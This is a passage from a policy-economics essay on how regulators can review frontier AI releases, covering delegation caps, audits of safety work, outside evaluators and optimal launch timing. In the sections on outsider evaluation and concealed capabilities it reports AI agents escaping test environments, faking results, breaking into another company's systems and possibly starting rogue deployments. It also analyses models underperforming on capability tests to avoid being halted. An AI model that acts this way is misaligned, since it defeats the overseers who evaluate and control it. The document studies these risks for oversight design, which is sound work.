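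In experiments, people and language models reveal more than the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), eight language models played the informed party and sent almost 40,000 messages. In theory, the messages could carry between 18 and 53 percent of the available information, depending on the bias, but on average they carried between 82 and 96 percent. The models usually stated the true value plus their own bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it. Earlier laboratory experiments found that human subjects also tend to reveal more than predicted. The formula therefore probably underestimates how much developers will reveal. But in both kinds of experiment the messages carried less information as the bias grew, and a company with billions at stake has more reason to choose its words carefully than a volunteer in a laboratory.

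### Letting the developer choose within limits

The institution can also use what the developer knows without asking for it, by announcing which decisions are permitted and letting the developer pick one. Economists, following work by Bengt Holmström in the 1970s, call this delegation, the same term they use when a government hands a decision to an institution more cautious than itself. Here, though, the institution hands part of the decision back to the developer, who is more lenient but better informed.

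In the release example, the best rule is to let the developer choose any level up to a cap of $1-b$. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give a general condition for such a cap, which is that it should be the reviewer's favourite level on average across the cases in which it binds. If it binds whenever $\theta$ is above $t$, the developer at $t$ wants exactly the cap, so

$$t + b = \frac{t+1}{2}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad t = 1 - 2b \quad\text{and a cap of}\quad 1 - b.$$

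If the developer's bias is 0.1, it may release as widely as it likes up to 0.9. It chooses $\theta + 0.1$ when $\theta$ is below 0.8, and 0.9 otherwise. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no other binding scheme does better in this example, even if it uses lotteries.

The table compares cheap talk with free choice and with choice up to the cap. Each percentage is the reviewer's average loss as a share of its loss if it decides with no information.

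| Developer's bias | Distinct messages | Loss with cheap talk | Loss if the developer chooses freely | Cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 37% | 12% | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 73% | 48% | 0.8 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 75% | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 100% | 108% | 0.7 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 300% | 0.5 | 100% |

Dessein shows more generally that the reviewer does better by handing the decision to the developer than by relying on what the developer says, provided the conflict between them isn't too large compared with the reviewer's uncertainty. In the table, giving the developer complete freedom beats relying on talk until the bias reaches about 0.29. A cap on the developer's choice always does at least as well as either, but at a bias of 1/2 the reviewer gains nothing from the developer's knowledge and might as well fix the level itself.

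Caution also adds much less to society's loss when the reviewer sets a cap than when it relies on cheap talk. The reviewer who wants $\theta - 0.1$ would lower the cap from 0.9 to 0.7, raising the loss from 0.009 to 0.015. With cheap talk, the same change of reviewer raised it from 0.031 to 0.071. A deliberately cautious institution therefore has good reason to rely more on limits than on what developers tell it.

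For frontier AI, a cap would let a developer act freely up to some level of scale or capability and require approval beyond it. The cap might apply to the compute used to train a model, the number of users it is released to, or the number of hours agents can work unattended. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit is a cap of this kind. If the cap is on capability and the developer does the measuring, the institution is again relying on cheap talk.

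A cap uses the developer's knowledge only if the developer wants a smaller release when its model is more dangerous. The developer in the earlier example earns 20 from a release whatever the risk, so it would release as widely as any cap allowed. Real developers bear some of the harm from an accident, so the danger probably has some effect on how large a release they want. But a developer bears a smaller share of the harm from a catastrophe than from an ordinary failure, so caps are likely to work best where the danger is moderate.

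### Two options, a menu or a lottery

This approach is less useful when the institution can only approve or refuse a release. *Accept or Reject* finds that when an uninformed decision-maker can only accept or reject a project, informative cheap talk leads to the same result as delegating the decision. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, finds that delegating a yes-or-no decision helps only if the reviewer would always make the same choice as the developer after seeing the developer's evidence. A cautious reviewer will often choose differently. Staged release, such as Anthropic's limited preview of Mythos, adds options between refusal and full release, and a cap can then help.

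A single range with a cap isn't always best, though. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which it is, and shows that they hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough. An example from *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026), adapted to the release scale, shows how a range can fail. The right release level for a model is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the developer always wants 0.1 more than that. If the reviewer permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the developer picks the right one each time, because 0.5 is closer to 0.4 than to 0.9. No cap can achieve this, because a cap high enough to allow 0.9 also lets the developer of the less safe model take 0.5.

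To design such a menu, the reviewer needs to know how likely each degree of danger is, and nobody knows this for a new kind of AI. Jia therefore asks what the reviewer should do if it knows only the average danger. The reviewer gets the best worst-case guarantee by drawing the cap at random, with odds announced beforehand, and letting the developer choose freely below it. This beats every fixed cap because no single pattern of dangers is the worst for all caps. Jia accepts that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon. A developer that drew a low cap while its competitor drew a high one would understandably object. The more useful lesson is that a cap that looks ideal under one set of assumptions may be poor under another.

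The developer may not know how dangerous its model is, because finding out is expensive. Freedom to choose the release level gives it some reason to investigate, since it can act on what it learns. Ball and Gao show that the reviewer can strengthen this reason by forbidding the level that an uninformed developer would pick. In the release example, a developer that has run no tests would choose about 0.6. If the rules exclude levels around 0.6, it must choose a level well below or above the one it prefers, unless it runs the tests and learns which level suits its model. They prove that when the developer's bias is small, the best set of permitted levels has both a gap of this kind and a cap. For AI, the gap carries a risk, because a developer that has run no tests might choose a wider release above it, so a regulator would want to require evidence of testing for those levels.

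### A cap is also a promise

Delegation within limits works only if the reviewer leaves the developer's choice alone. When a developer with a bias of 0.1 picks 0.5, the reviewer can work out that $\theta$ is 0.4 and will want to cut the release to that level. If developers expect this, they will no longer choose honestly, and the reviewer loses the information that made the cut possible. This is time inconsistency again, but here the reviewer is tempted to be too strict.

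In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) study a decision-maker who can always overrule the informed party and keeps its promises only to protect its reputation. In the release example, a reviewer that breaks its promise once gains 0.01 on that decision. If developers then fall back on cheap talk, it loses 0.022 on each later one. It will keep the promise if each decision matters to it at least 31 percent as much as the one before. With a bias of 0.25, the threshold is 60 percent. Alonso and Matouschek find that for small biases, the best arrangement is nearly always to approve every proposal up to a certain size and to decide larger ones without relying on the proposal.

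A right of veto creates a similar difficulty, because a developer that expects a veto will tailor what it proposes. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. For ordinary software, this supports trusting developers within their limits. The conflict is more plausibly extreme for a model that might cause a catastrophe, so the institution should probably keep its veto for releases above the cap and not use it below.

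### When the reviewer can't see the safety work

The model's safety was fixed in the release example, but in the earlier example with a caution weight, safety depends on work that costs the developer 8 and cuts expected harm from 50 to 10. A release earns the developer 20, and the model's benefit to society is 100 with probability 0.8 and 15 otherwise.

If the reviewer can't see whether the developer did the safety work, the chance of release is the same either way, so the developer skips the work and saves the 8. A reviewer with a weight of 2.5 expects this, counts the harm as 125 and refuses even the model with a benefit of 100, so society gets nothing. A reviewer with a weight of 1 would release that model and achieve 40. The cautious institution is worse than ordinary discretion when the work is hidden. A binding rule that allows release only after safety work has the same problem, because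 nobody can tell whether the work was done.

An audit can change this even if it is far from perfect. Suppose it catches skipped work with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. A developer that expects release after a clean audit then earns $16 - 8 = 8$ by doing the work and $16(1-d)$ by skipping it. It therefore does the work if $d$ is at least one half, and society gets 64.

| | Caution weight 1 | Caution weight 2.5 |
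|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees the work | 40 | 64 |
| Reviewer doesn't see the work | 40 | 0 |
| Audit catches at least half of skipped work | 40 | 64 or 0 |

The audit doesn't help the lenient reviewer, who would release the useful model even after the audit caught the developer. Caution and inspection are useful here only in combination. A government that appoints a strict reviewer before it can inspect developers may do worse than one that appoints nobody.

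The last entry in the table has two values because the outcome depends on what the reviewer and the developer expect of each other. A reviewer convinced that the developer skipped the work will refuse approval even after a clean audit, since the audit might have missed something. The developer then has no reason to do the work, and the reviewer turns out to be right. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes the same problem in cheap talk, where a decision-maker who ignores all advice gives the adviser no reason to find anything out. Only an audit that never misses skipped work rules this outcome out. With a weaker audit, the institution has to persuade developers early on that good work leads to approval, perhaps by publishing the reasons for its first few decisions.

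A stricter reviewer needs better evidence. If $s$ is the chance that the developer skipped the work despite a clean audit, a reviewer with a weight of $c$ releases the useful model only if

$$c\,(10 + 40s) \le 100.$$

A reviewer with a weight of 2.5 will accept up to a 75 percent chance that the work is missing. The limit falls to 25 percent with a weight of 5 and to about 6 percent with a weight of 8. If the reviewer starts from even odds, the audit has to catch 67 percent of skipped work to meet the limit at a weight of 5, and 93 percent at a weight of 8. A society that wants a very cautious institution therefore also needs very good audits.

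False alarms cause a subtler problem. An audit might catch 80 percent of skipped work but also flag 10 percent of the models whose developers did the work. If all developers did the work, every flag would be a false alarm, so a reviewer would release the flagged models. But then developers could skip the work without being blocked. In the best outcome available to a reviewer with a weight of 2.5, developers skip the work 27 percent of the time, just often enough to justify blocking flagged models, and society gets about 47. A fixed rule against releasing flagged models would raise this to about 57 by getting all developers to do the work, but every model it blocked would be safe. Officials would find the rule very hard to defend in individual cases and would be tempted to make exceptions, which commitment is supposed to prevent.

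### What outsiders saw in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has measured whether outsiders would catch more than half of skipped safety work or much less, although the answer matters a great deal. A developer could find out by deliberately skipping some of this work on a test model and seeing whether outside evaluators notice.

Most outside evaluators get limited access, limited technical information and little time. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists 15 METR reports on particular models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. Outsiders can test a model without permission if its weights are published, but the weights reveal little about how the developer trained it or what the developer has built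 since.

Even when a developer cooperates, an evaluator still relies on the developer's word. Before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. Such answers are better than statements that carry no consequences if false, because a specific written claim can later be proved wrong and embarrass the company. They are still much weaker than inspection, since the embarrassment may come only after the release.

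METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is the most thorough look inside frontier AI companies so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR assessed each company as a whole and didn't tie the assessment to any release. This approach suits companies that use unreleased models internally, because pre-release tests would miss those models for as long as they stayed internal.

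METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't yet have made these deployments hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. No outsider could have reached this conclusion from the public models alone. METR listed a second exercise for August to October 2026.

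The terms of the first exercise were better than earlier ones, under which METR needed some companies' approval before publishing its reports. The companies could still redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions. Any company could also leave silently any time before it approved the use of its information.

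Letting companies withdraw from an assessment without public notice is a significant concession because it weakens the pressure to disclose bad results. If the public knows which companies have agreed to an assessment, a company with bad results can't gain much by withdrawing, because people will assume the worst. This pressure can bring out a lot of information without legal compulsion. When companies can leave secretly, readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew, and the companies that stay may be those with the least to hide. A regulator that can't compel an assessment could recover much of the pressure by publishing the list of participants on the first day.

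METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it admits that this influenced the silent exit, its choice of which redactions to contest, and its decision to leave out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It takes no payment for the work, but companies provide access and free use of their models. A reviewer with legal powers would be less dependent, though it would still need developers' help to understand what it found.

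Embedded evaluators could see more than visitors can. The report drew on an exercise in which an outside red team, a group that looks for weaknesses by attacking a system, worked from within Anthropic. Amodei's later commitment to give evaluators access like that of employees goes further. Such access matters in the example with hidden safety work because a finished model may show little trace of the work that went into it. An evaluator who watches the training can see whether the company filtered the training environments, rather than having to guess from tests of the finished model.

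After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR asked for independent investigations of serious incidents. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants the investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Such an investigation comes too late to stop the incident, but developers who expect one face a higher chance that someone will discover work they skipped.

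Employees are another source of information. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects frontier developers' safety staff from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. In the example, an audit that catches 30 percent of skipped work achieves nothing alone. If employees would independently report another 30 percent of cases, the two together catch 51 percent, which is just enough to make the work worthwhile. Legal protection requires few resources and can help reveal facts that tests of a finished model can't show, though staff may still stay silent because they own shares in the company or are loyal to their colleagues.

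Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon be unable to check developers' claims about loss of control. It adds that this could undermine laws that depend on such claims, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. An institution could then have the legal power to block a model's release but no sound basis for deciding when to do so.

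### Systems that conceal what they can do

Even full access to a model may not show an institution what the model can do if it behaves differently when tested. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian 2026) builds on a model in which a more capable system can imitate a less capable one, but not the reverse. A system that completes a difficult task must have the ability to do it, while one that fails may either lack the ability or be imitating a less capable system. Tests are therefore much better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than at showing that it lacks one.

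Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models when an AI system would have reason to conceal its capability. Humans in the model would halt a system they recognised as highly capable, but such systems are rare enough that humans let any system that appears weak continue. If a highly capable system expects to gain more by continuing than it loses by concealing its capability, after accounting for the chance that evaluators catch it, then all such systems conceal. The evaluation then reveals nothing about capability, which is what humans need to know to decide whether to halt a system.

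This also applies to a system that shares human goals and expects to do good, because it too has an incentive to continue. In the model, concealment is therefore not evidence of bad intentions. The result is theoretical and assumes that systems weigh the consequences of a test in this way, but Mohseni notes that researchers can already make language models deliberately underperform on capability tests.

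Mohseni advises against making a halt depend on capability alone. If it did, a model would have an incentive to hide what it can do, much as companies have an incentive to find that their models fall just below a threshold. This is a difficulty for most if-then thresholds, which use dangerous capabilities as the trigger. An institution could reduce the model's incentive by basing its decision partly on things the model doesn't control, such as the amount of training compute or the safety work that inspectors have confirmed. A capable model with good safeguards would then have less to lose by showing what it can do.

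Evaluators can also examine how a model reaches its answers. In the GPT-5 assessment, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. This method depends on the written reasoning being accurate, which a developer's training can affect. METR now recommends examining whether training has suppressed evidence of worse misbehaviour, which an evaluator can't do with the finished model alone.

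## How much caution is worth its cost

A reviewer might hold back a frontier model because a catastrophe would be terrible and permanent, or because developers will cut corners if they expect leniency. These reasons are easy to confuse because both lead to a refusal. The risk of catastrophe can justify a long wait even at a caution weight of 1. Only the need to deter corner-cutting calls for a weight above 1, and then only up to a point, as with Rogoff's central banker.

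### Waiting before a step that nobody can undo

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when development can be postponed but not undone. They showed that if better information will arrive later, society should be more reluctant to develop than the expected costs and benefits alone suggest, even if it is neutral toward risk. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

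Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model brings benefits of 100 and a catastrophe would cause harm of 1,000. The risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 2 percent or 14 percent, so the expected harm is 80 and an immediate release has an expected gain of 20. Six months of testing would show which risk is correct, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 90. Society would then release the model only if the risk was 2 percent, for an expected gain of $0.5 \times (90 - 20) = 35$, so waiting is better even though releasing now looks worthwhile.

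A reviewer with a caution weight of 1 would therefore wait. A reviewer with a weight of 5 would also wait, but society would gain nothing from the test, because the reviewer would then refuse the safer model. Five times its expected harm of 20 is 100, which is more than 90.

Option value also depends on somebody learning something during the delay. Some side effects appear only when many people use a technology, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, so people may learn more from a small release than from a long wait. Waiting can also do irreversible harm if people die whom the technology would have saved.

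### What delay means for people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) therefore compares launching such an AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette.

The simplest version asks whether to launch now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, they all face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies immediately. With a probability of failure $x$, launching increases life expectancy if

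$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which means $x$ is below about 97 percent. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the assumption about longevity. If success would give people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 percent.

Society can also launch later, after more safety work. Let $p(t)$ be the risk of failure at time $t$, $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces it, $m_0 = 1/40$ the yearly death rate before the launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after a successful one. If waiting is worthwhile at all, the best moment to launch satisfies

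$$r\,p(t) = m_0\,\big(1-p(t)\big) - m_1.$$

The gain from waiting slightly longer is the reduction in risk. The loss is the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small allowance for the life people enjoy while they wait. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the gain and loss are equal when the risk has fallen to 19 percent. If it halves the risk every year, they are equal at 3.4 percent.

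Bostrom then adds further considerations one at a time. The table gives the best wait when the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| Risk if launched today | Counting years of life only | Discounting the future by 3% a year | Life after launch also twice as good | Also averse to risk | Risk left at launch in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None | 5% |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years | 18% |
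| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

Discounting makes people more willing to wait for the launch because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries they hope to gain. The prospect of a better life afterward makes them less patient. Risk-averse people value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries, so they gamble less readily.

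When safety work is slow, the best launch date can depend heavily on how the outcome is valued. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately when counting only years of life, but to wait 29 years with 3 percent discounting. Using these figures requires knowing how fast safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

### The price of a higher caution weight

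Bostrom doesn't consider a cautious reviewer, but the formula makes it easy to add one. A reviewer who multiplies the expected harm by $c$ waits longer by

$$\frac{\ln c}{r}$$

years, assuming that a reviewer with a weight of 1 would have waited too. With the risk starting at 20 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, a weight of 5 adds about 15 years to the best wait of eight months. The risk at launch falls from 19 percent to 4 percent, but a third of the people alive today die before then. Their average life expectancy falls from about 1,120 years to 920.

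If safety work halves the risk every year, the same weight adds only 2.3 years of delay and reduces life expectancy by about 3 percent. The loss from extra caution is therefore small when safety research is fast and very large when it is slow. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to do safety work, a reviewer with a weight of 5 forgoes only 1 out of a possible 65. If the reviewer delays something that would save many lives, the effect on developers must be much larger to make up for the delay.

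### Pausing late, and pausing with tests

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk falls at a constant rate, but researchers may learn faster once they can study the dangerous system itself. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, building such a system takes five years, during which the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, 10 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. If an immediate launch would have carried a 20 percent risk, the best pause after the system is built lasts 3.6 months. For a 50 percent risk, it lasts 1.3 years.

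If society could also build the system sooner, it would often want to. Bostrom's advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip the five years of development, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

This requires a finished but unreleased system to be fairly safe. In the main version of Bostrom's model, nothing can go wrong with the AI until somebody launches it, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during training and testing. Gan treats a month of delay as worthwhile only if it removes more hazard later than existing models create in the meantime. Bostrom also considers a version in which the death rate doubles once the system exists. In the five-year scenario above, with a starting risk of 50 percent, this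 shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 3.6 months. If medicine had instead already reduced the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause would be 6.1 years.

Bostrom's last model adds tests. Society doesn't know how dangerous the finished system is, so it starts by giving equal probability to seven levels of risk from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

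In the five-year scenario, the best fixed pause without tests is 1.5 years, with an average risk at launch of 15.1 percent. With tests, the average pause rises to 3 years and the average risk falls to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, where the system exists from the start, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, but the average risk at launch rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. In both scenarios, tests make people better off by their own standards, by 1.7 and 3 percent respectively, because they can launch sooner when the tests go well and wait longer when they don't.

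The gains from testing are small because the tests are so weak, and they also depend on somebody acting on a bad result. A developer that will launch on a fixed date whatever the tests show gains nothing from them. Option value therefore gives society another reason to want developers to commit to a plan that responds to evidence.

### Leaving out future generations

All of these calculations count only people alive today, so they leave out everyone who might be born later and therefore most of what human extinction would destroy. Bostrom states this restriction and says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

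In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this disclaimer inadequate because policymakers may take the conclusions literally. He also objects that the analysis counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want, and never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody launches such a system. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly points out that people want the world not to end and their children to be happy. Bostrom replies that, although love for children favours waiting, people also love their elderly parents, which favours hurrying.

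Oliver Habryka objects that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answers that he regards the interests of existing people as only one part of morality, though one worth working out separately. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means the waits in the table can't be used as estimates of how long society should wait.

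Another commenter tested how much the restriction matters by rerunning the first timing model, assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, this assumption lengthens the best wait from eight months to 11 years. A caution weight of 3 has about the same effect, but a society that cares about its descendants should count them in the harm from a catastrophe instead of raising the weight. Its reviewer would then wait 11 years with a weight of 1.

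Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that deploying AGI could be rational for humanity as a whole even at a risk of a few percent, because waiting exposes humanity to other dangers. Binder also worries that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

### When the benefit is wealth instead of long life

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify. In the model, society can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate $g$ but carries a yearly extinction risk $\delta$. Society decides how long to run the AI before switching it off for good.

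Americans appear to value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption per person. This multiple rises as people get richer, because another year of a comfortable life is worth more to them than another purchase. The best time to switch the AI off is when the multiple reaches $g/\delta$, the growth rate divided by the risk. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, that point comes when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

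How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness (a risk-aversion parameter of 1), society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster (a parameter of 2), society stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, $g/\delta$ is 5, which is below six, so society never switches the AI on.

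Even infinite wealth may not justify much risk of extinction. With the higher risk aversion, unlimited consumption would raise the value of a year of life from 6 units to at most 7. In a world that would otherwise not grow, this justifies at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. Jones finds that society would accept far more risk if AI also made people live longer, because the added years directly offset those that extinction would take away. This explains most of the gap between Jones's limits and Bostrom's 97 percent, so the two disagree mainly about what AI will provide and only partly about how cautious to be.

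Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, summarises Jones's paper and adds two considerations. First, the economy would still grow by about 2 percent a year without the AI. In one case, this cuts the optimal time to keep the AI running from 37 years to 15. Second, society can pause to make the AI safer before using it. Houlden's example is a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk. If the pause cuts that risk by a tenth or a twentieth, society gains up to 3.3 percent of the value of the future in some cases, but in most it loses a little because growth arrives later.

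Houlden also calculated the best length of pause and originally concluded that a pause was worthwhile only under fairly narrow conditions. In August 2025 he reported an error in that calculation. The program had returned solutions that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is best in more cases than he first found.

Faster growth can also strengthen the case for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even an almost negligible long-run risk of extinction. The planner would give up more when AI makes the economy grow faster, because there is more to lose. This is compatible with Jones's result, because growth justifies accepting risk only if society can't have the growth without the risk.

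### How a pause can misfire

A pause can also do harm that none of these models include. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Work may move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes if national security work is exempt. Computers and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that progress is sudden and more dangerous when the pause ends. Enforcing the pause might require a system of control that makes the future more totalitarian.

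Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes. Several of them, such as work moving elsewhere, are ways a pause could fail to stop AI development, so they are reasons for better enforcement at least as much as reasons not to pause. But better enforcement worsens another danger on the list, that a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban.

Endless postponement could arise in at least two ways without anyone planning it. Officials who are much more reluctant to launch now than later may postpone each time the launch date arrives. Or the officials in charge may always be healthy, middle-aged people who are able to wait for decades. When they grow old and want to hurry, younger officials replace them. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent endless delay, but he is more concerned about an international body with broad discretion over timing.

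A deliberately cautious institution is close to what he describes. It would give in to the temptation to delay, whereas Kydland and Prescott's policymaker gives in to the temptation to act. A pause that expires on a fixed date unless the institution publishes new evidence would offer some protection. If a developer voluntarily uses up its lead over competitors by pausing, the pause ends when they catch up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, though it may last only a few months.

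### What happened when drug approval became stricter

Drug regulators have faced a similar choice for decades, and economists have measured some of the results. In the early 1960s doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring manufacturers to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is effective as well as safe.

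Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that new drug introductions fell from about 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He attributed the decline to the 1962 Drug Amendments and found little sign that they had kept useless drugs off the market. He estimated that patients lost as much as they would have from a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

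McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) disputed how Peltzman estimated the benefits to patients. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had no equivalent of the American law. The law probably did slow innovation, but by less than the American figures alone suggest.

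Fear of blame may have made officials strict about AI models in 2026, and it also affects drug regulators. Newspapers can photograph the victims of a harmful drug, but patients who die waiting for a good one rarely learn that it could have saved them. This doesn't prove that the standard for approving drugs is too strict.

A conventional drug trial accepts a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat tested that standard for 25 of the deadliest diseases. They used data on the death and disability each disease causes to compare the harm from approving a useless drug with the harm from rejecting a good one, then calculated the error rate that would minimise the total expected harm.

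| Disease | Conventional chance of approving a useless drug | Best chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.5% | 23.9–27.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 2.5% | 1.2–1.5% |

A single level of caution can be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. The conventional standard is much too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, but slightly too lenient for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly.

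Appointing a cautious reviewer for AI could add to caution that already exists. Suppose a legislature writes a caution weight of 5, which works well in the earlier example, into the reviewer's mandate. If fear of blame leads the reviewer to multiply that weight by 2.5, the actual weight is 12.5. In that example, a reviewer with a weight above 10 refuses every model, so society's gain falls from 64 to zero. A legislature should find out how cautious its officials already are before it requires more caution.

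However, an official's fear of blame depends on the type of harm. Nobody would be left to blame them after human extinction. Officials might therefore be too strict about moderate, visible harms and not strict enough about the worst ones.

### A risk that everybody shares

The FDA could in principle follow Isakov and colleagues' advice and accept more risk for pancreatic cancer drugs than for prostate cancer drugs. Each group of patients would get a standard that suited it, and individuals could still refuse the drug. But an AI launch that might kill everyone can have only one date for the whole world, and people disagree about what it should be. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, someone with 10 years left to live would wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left would wait almost 13 years.

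A regulator can also test a drug on a sample. If a side effect affects 1 patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one case. Limited release works similarly for harms that affect users separately, such as faulty code or bad medical advice. It gives much less protection against a model that escapes human control, because one copy might be enough to harm everybody. Evaluators can still test such a model for warning signs, but they can't estimate the risk of a catastrophe by counting how often one happens in a small group.

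Mistakes about drugs also average out, because if the FDA approves one bad drug among a hundred, the benefits of the other 99 remain. An AI release that caused extinction would also eliminate the benefits of every later release. Estimates of the harm from a catastrophe should include those lost benefits, so even a reviewer with a weight of 1 should be much stricter about a risk of extinction than a drug regulator is about an ordinary side effect.

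The method of Isakov and colleagues may therefore suit AI-assisted fraud and hacking, where there are many incidents to count, better than loss of control. Where there are no incidents to count, a regulator could compare how badly each rule might turn out. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) takes this approach with 13 sets of assumptions about, for example, how productive safety research is and how well its results transfer to stronger models. For each set, the regulator calculates how far the probability of catastrophe under each rule exceeds the lowest probability it could have achieved had it known those assumptions were true. It then picks the rule whose largest gap is smallest. This method doesn't require agreement on how likely each set is, but someone still has to choose which sets to include, and a sufficiently extreme assumption could determine the result.

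## Whether a cautious institution keeps its independence

A government that appoints a cautious reviewer can also dismiss one. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), the economist Bennett McCallum raised this as an objection to delegation in general. A government that can't be relied on to keep inflation low can't be relied on to leave a strict central banker alone either. Once firms and workers have agreed on wages, the government gains as much by dismissing the banker as it would by creating inflation itself. A contract like Walsh's has the same weakness, since the government can decline to collect the penalty. McCallum concluded that such arrangements "merely relocate" the time inconsistency.

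In the earlier example with safety work, a reviewer with a caution weight of 5 refuses an unsafe model that has a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 50. The government could then gain 50 by immediately replacing the reviewer with a lenient one. If developers expect this, they skip the safety work, and appointing the cautious reviewer achieves nothing.

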